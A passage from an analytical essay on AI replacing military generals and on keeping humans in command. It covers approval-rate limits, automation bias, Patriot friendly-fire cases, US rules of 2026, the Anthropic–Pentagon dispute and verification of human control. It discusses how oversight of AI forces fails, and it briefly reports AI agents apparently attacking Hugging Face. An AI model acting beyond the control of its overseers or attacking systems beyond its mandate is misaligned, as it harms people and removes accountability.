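Sharpe's other argument still holds. He writes that wars happen because people decide on them, and he expects people to go on deciding as long as war affects human lives. Replacing the soldiers would not change this, because bombs would still fall on cities and borders would still move. Even Lacey leaves people to decide whether to go to war. But in a democracy the government makes that decision, so the argument supports a continuing role for ministers more than for generals.

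Political advice requires both knowledge and independence. An AI could estimate whether an army was strong enough for the task, and it would have no promotion to lose by being frank. When Neiberg's class asked an AI tool to criticise a proposal to give Saudi Arabia more advanced weapons to fight the Houthis in Yemen, it listed seven possible consequences, including a wider war. But a minister who dislikes an answer can ask again. If 30 per cent of a model's replies support an invasion, ten attempts give him a 97 per cent chance of getting at least one that does. He could also dismiss generals until he found one who agreed with him, but parliament and the newspapers would notice. A general's objection is also harder to ignore because he can resign in public.

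Unlike the other functions, accountability is not a skill. An AI could keep a complete record of why it ordered an attack, which most generals don't do. But accountability also requires someone whom a court, a government or a bereaved family can blame, and who has something to lose. A machine that can't suffer can't be punished, as Sparrow argued, and making it better at planning would not change that. A machine might be able to answer for a war only if it had interests of its own and the law treated it as a person, and an army led by such a machine would have a non-human general.

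Until then, people remain responsible even if AI makes the decisions. But a general who took the blame for an AI's campaign without being able to direct it would hardly be exercising generalship.

### Governments without generals

In Riley's account, a government sets the ends of a war and a general finds the ways to achieve them. Suppose ministers set the aims and limits of a campaign, an AI plans and directs it, and the ministers can change its orders or stop it at any time and must answer to parliament for the result. The ministers are still in command, because they have both the authority to direct the force and the responsibility for what it does. The country might still have officers with the rank of general who bought and tested the systems and carried out ceremonial duties, but none of them would be doing what Riley means by generalship.

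Frederick the Great and Napoleon were both rulers and generals, and they knew a great deal about war. A cabinet with an AI could fill both roles without that knowledge.

If the ministers really could stop the force, people would control such a war and answer for it, so it would not be ungoverned. Generals might also keep their posts while the fighting ran too fast for them to control, and the war would then be ungoverned even though the profession had survived. Ungoverned war and the end of generalship could therefore happen separately, though Riley presents them as parts of one disaster.

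A country without generals would lose the people whose duty is to tell the government when it can't win, and who can refuse an order. In August 1991, officers of a Soviet special unit refused to storm the Russian parliament for the leaders of a coup, and the coup collapsed within days. Lindsay expects AI to be especially useful to authoritarian governments, because they already watch their people closely and agree internally on what they want. A dictator who could direct his forces through an AI would have less reason to listen to his generals.

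## Would keeping humans in the command loop work?

Keeping humans in the loop works only if they have the time and information to reject what a machine proposes, and if their army can survive the delay. A rule that a person must approve every attack would not by itself stop an AI from leading a force, because officers could approve thousands of attacks in a campaign that a machine had planned. To keep a general in command, the rule would also have to require human approval of the campaign's objectives.

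### Four kinds of control

Most proposals for human control take one of four forms, and an army could combine them.

| Proposal | What it would stop | What it would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every attack | A machine attacking a target that nobody has looked at | Hasty approval, and a machine that plans the campaign |
| A person watches and can halt the force | A mistake that lasts long enough for someone to notice | The first wrong attack, and anything that happens while the enemy jams the link |
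| People set the time, area and types of target in advance | A machine force widening the war by itself | Mistakes within the limits |
| People keep selected decisions, such as going to war | A war that no government chose | Machine control of the fighting after that |

A general might set limits in advance, allowing an AI to defend a river for 48 hours and attack only military vehicles within 20 kilometres of the bank. If the AI misread a signal and began to escalate, it could do terrible damage along the river but could not bomb the enemy's capital. The limits would still apply if communications were jammed, because each machine would store them.

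Reserving decisions for people protects generalship only if enough decisions are reserved. If people decide only whether to go to war, they have little more than the role Husain and Allen left them in hyperwar. If they also decide which cities to attack, when to commit the reserves and when to retreat, generals still have most of their job.

Annett and Giordano, who work at the US National Defense University but give their own views, combine several of these controls in a model they call "synthesized command". Software that sorts intelligence would have more freedom than software that attacks, and a person would have to approve each target and each attack. Designers would write the system's basic logic, commanders would set the limits of the mission, and supervisors in the field would stay in contact with the system and could override or stop it. The system would have to warn the supervisors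 of every anomaly in time for them to act, and it would record its actions and their instructions.

The warning is the weakest part of the model, because an AI that mistakes a shelter for a headquarters with 98 per cent confidence has no anomaly to report. The model also needs its chain of accountability to work without failure at the moment of attack, and an enemy that can jam communications will try to prevent that. Annett and Giordano accept that human checks cause delay, but argue that the delay allows more accurate judgement. They don't test this claim, and a five-second delay would leave very little time for judgement.

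Simmons-Edler and colleagues would not require a person in every low-level loop. They argue that phrases such as "meaningful human control" don't specify what engineers should measure, and that people who are formally in the loop often defer to bad advice. They want governments to agree on tests of how reliably a model identifies targets, how much worse it performs in unfamiliar conditions, and how its performance changes after deployment. A voluntary consortium of states would keep the tests up to date.

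But they would ban AI outright from making nuclear launch decisions, even with human oversight, and from commanding human soldiers. They call systems that command soldiers "AI generals". Others call the idea "minotaur warfare", because the machine would act as the head and the humans as the body.

This ban comes closer to Riley's concern than any of the rules on weapons, but its scope is odd. Taken literally, it would forbid software from telling a gun crew which tank to fire at, which is tactical work, but would not forbid an AI from running a whole campaign if all its troops were robots.

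### National rules in late 2026

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The revised version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, but it does not require a human in every loop. Breaking Defense quoted a statement made at the release that the directive did not prohibit the development of "any particular weapon system".

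Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision repeated the phrase about human judgment without clarifying it. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the vagueness is deliberate. In 2016 the United States told the United Nations that the right level of judgment depends on where and how a weapon operates. This flexibility is reasonable, since a gun defending a ship and a drone over a town need different rules, but it makes a breach hard to prove.

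The directive's definitions also leave gaps. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm against a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may attack them individually or whether an operator has to select them again.

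The directive does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapons, so it might not cover an AI commander, such as a program that plans a campaign and sends orders to human officers. The Department of Defense also excluded cyberspace capabilities, so the directive would not cover AI agents that attack computer networks.

President Trump ordered a further revision in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals", which seems to exclude machines. But it defines control as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary, so an officer on the loop could meet that definition without approving any attack beforehand.

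American targeting doctrine had already moved the same way. Bloomberg reporters saw an unpublished April 2026 revision that describes a future in which AI starts actions and people monitor them, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revision says the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too much on AI and holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

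Congress may make some of this law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would require a means of human supervision, a way to stop each system, a fail-safe that restores manual control, and records of how the system chose its targets. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would forbid AI from deciding on a nuclear launch, but not from helping to choose nuclear targets. It would also create a database of failures and near misses, which would help show how often these systems fail.

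Britain requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Its 2024 guidance proposes outside audits and a list of decisions that commanders may not delegate, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that the guidance isn't binding. China has proposed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. To count as unacceptable, a weapon must, among other things, be impossible to switch off and learn to exceed human expectations, so an army could avoid the ban by fitting an off switch. Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that such extreme definitions exclude most current and near-future weapons.

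### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 tested whether an AI company could set the limits instead. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It said that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but did not say that such weapons would always be wrong.

In March, after talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain under two laws. Anthropic sued over both designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck one down as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said it might ask the full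 court to review the decision.

The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage". It pointed out that the model's built-in restrictions had already blocked requests from government users. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, replied that Congress had written the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that was open about its safety restrictions, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

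Neither court decided whether autonomous weapons are lawful or reliable. The cases were about procurement and retaliation, so they mainly established who may restrict the weapons. A company's refusal can stop a dangerous use even when every officer wants to go ahead. But soldiers could die if a model stopped working during a battle, and voters can't remove a company's directors. The June memorandum favors the Pentagon's position. It requires contracts, or other means, to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that soldiers depend on. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, a provision that the Council on Foreign Relations links to the Anthropic dispute. In the United States, the limits on military AI will therefore have to come mainly from the government.

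### Sixty approvals an hour

If an AI proposes 600 attacks an hour and ten officers share the work of approving them, each officer has one minute per attack, assuming he never takes a break.

In a minute, an officer can look at an image or two, see whether the target is inside the permitted area and check it against a list of protected places. He can't send a second drone to look from another angle, call a nearby unit to ask whether its soldiers are in the building, or watch long enough to learn who lives there. He would struggle to judge whether destroying the target is worth the likely civilian deaths. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, ten officers can handle 40 attacks an hour, and checking 600 an hour would take 150 officers.

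The headquarters could use its officers' time better by checking some targets for longer than others. If 540 of the proposed targets are drones in flight or armoured vehicles in open country, and an officer can check each in 30 seconds, that leaves 330 minutes of officers' time for the other 60 targets, or five and a half minutes each. But the AI would probably do the sorting, so a bus that it mistook for an armoured vehicle would get the 30-second check.

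A more accurate AI makes the officer's job harder in one respect, because he may stop looking for mistakes when they are rare. If he reviews one proposal a minute and one in 100 is wrong, he will see a mistake only about once every 100 minutes.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues measured automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's advice, in two experiments published in 2024. People on a simulated drone mission saw a quick series of targets, each marked as an enemy or an ally. They then had to identify one from memory and decide whether to fire. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they changed their minds more than half the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent before the advice to about 50 per cent after it. The participants were not trained officers, and no real lives were at stake.

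Training may help. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave an aircraft-identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People who knew a little about AI tended to trust it too much, but those who knew the most were less likely to.

The two fatal Patriot shootings of friendly aircraft in 2003 show that a crew in combat may accept a computer's mistake. In one, Patriot's software classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery received no identification signal from the aircraft, and it lacked its own link to headquarters because its communications equipment had not arrived. The crew could have held fire, but it had little time and accepted the computer's classification.

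Less than two weeks later, another crew saw what looked like an incoming missile. By Scharre's account, the crew received an order to ready its launchers while the system was set to fire automatically. The system fired at the US Navy F/A-18. The person on the loop had not understood what his order would do.

The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later found that Patriot crews had trained to trust the software. Its designers expected heavy missile attacks, but during the main fighting the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. If the software had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. Almost a third of its alarms would have been wrong, and a crew that nearly always believed the computer would have fired on allied aircraft.

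Officers have also approved targets hurriedly when nobody was attacking their headquarters. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported that Israeli intelligence officers it interviewed sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a person Lavender had marked in Gaza, mainly checking that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli military disputed the account and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. Twenty seconds is less than half the time the American Maven operator had for each target.

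Software could improve some of these checks. Targeting experts told Bloomberg that a program might compare each target with public maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine. In the imagined strike on a shelter, such a check might have shown that the building was a school. It would work best if its designers built it separately from the program that proposed the attack, so that the two were less likely to make the same mistake.

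### If waiting loses the war

Petraeus and Flanagan warn that the side waiting for human approval will lose, which is a serious objection to keeping humans in the command loop. No government will accept defeat for the sake of a careful procedure. But approval takes much less time in some places than in others.

If a drone takes 20 minutes to reach its target, an officer can check the target during the flight without delaying the attack. The army has to decide in advance what the drone will do if it loses its link before the officer answers. Turning back may waste the drone, but attacking anyway removes the human from the loop. A ship's crew defending against a missile may have less than 30 seconds to respond. For a general planning an attack that takes ten and a half days to prepare, an extra hour of thought adds only 0.4 per cent to the preparation time.

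Governments can also buy forces that can survive a first attack. If waiting for approval means an army loses 10 per cent of its drones in the opening attack, it can make up the loss by starting with about 11 per cent more. If it would lose 80 per cent, it would need five times as many drones, which would be too expensive. Decoys, spare communications and headquarters in several places also reduce losses. A force that can survive the first attack has less reason to let its machines shoot at the first suspicious signal.

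None of this helps much against an enemy whose AI plans far better, not just faster. An army could have an equally good AI draft several plans and let a general choose between them. The general would need staff who could find faults in a plan without the AI's help, so the army would have to train people to do work that a machine usually does.

The third answer is for both sides to accept the same limits. In the version of the delegation game where each state does best by copying the other, both can keep requiring human approval as long as each believes the other does too. But it is hard to give either side a good reason to believe this.

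### Checking the other side's software

Inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles could count missiles and watch the other side destroy them. Human control is harder to inspect, because a software update could let a drone attack without a person's approval and leave its appearance unchanged. Just Security describes two American drones, the Altius 600 and 700, that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves. The maker's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. The maker and the military chose to keep the operator, and they could reverse that choice.

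A rival might be able to tell whether people approve a force's shots by timing its reactions. If drones return fire within half a second, nobody approved the shot. A 30-second wait wouldn't prove that someone did, because a programmer could have added the delay to give that impression.

Records offer a better check, though only after the event. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states keep evidence of each attack, including what the operator saw and did. A computer would turn each record into a short code that would no longer match the record if anyone altered it. The state could hand over the codes and keep the records secret until an inspector asked about a particular attack. This would expose some lies, but it would not show whether the operator had thought about the target, and a state might leave an embarrassing attack out of the archive.

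Inspecting the software directly raises a harder problem, because an enemy with a copy can practise deceiving it, as the amateur Go player's victories showed. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose that each government test its own systems against shared standards, which would protect secrets. Such tests might make the systems safer, but a rival would still have to trust the results.

Limits on the location and number of weapons would be easier to verify than a requirement for human control, because satellites and radar can detect violations. Two states could agree to keep armed drones 50 kilometres from a border, or limit how many a ship carries near a disputed island. These limits wouldn't keep a person in the loop, but they would reduce the damage that machines can do before a person intervenes. States have no binding treaty on autonomous weapons, since the Geneva conference of November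 2026 agreed only to more work on an instrument.

### Hotlines, signals and pauses

Opponents can also prepare in case a limit fails. During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's messages took about 12 hours to reach Kennedy in readable form. In 1963 the two governments set up a direct teleprinter link, the first hotline between Washington and Moscow.

A hotline alone is too slow to stop a flash war. Suppose it takes five minutes to reach somebody with the authority to stop the fighting, and the opposing machines exchange attacks every ten seconds. They will complete 30 exchanges in that time. If each is 20 per cent larger than the last, the fighting will have grown more than 200-fold.

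An automatic pause could make the call useful. A navy might program its drones to stop advancing after ten exchanges, when the fighting would have grown about sixfold, and wait for an officer to tell them to continue. The drones could still shoot down anything that attacked them, so pausing would be less dangerous than ceasing fire altogether. A government could adopt this rule without a treaty and tell its opponent in advance, so that the opponent did not mistake a pause for a trap or a breakdown.

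Agreed signals could prevent some fights. Under their 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at each other's ships, and their navies used signals to announce dangerous manoeuvres. They also met every year to discuss what had gone wrong. In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. A drone boat might broadcast that it had no crew, or that it had malfunctioned and was returning home. An enemy could fake such a signal to get closer, but could not expect anyone to believe it again.

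The United States and China took a first step towards such measures in September 2026. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. The Chinese government called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The next exchange was due by November.

The channel will help only if somebody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. The person who answers also has to know what happened. OpenAI discovered only a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended that its own agents had probably carried it out. If a Chinese or American swarm attacked by mistake, the officer who answered would need to know within minutes whether it belonged to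 his side, and have the authority to recall it.
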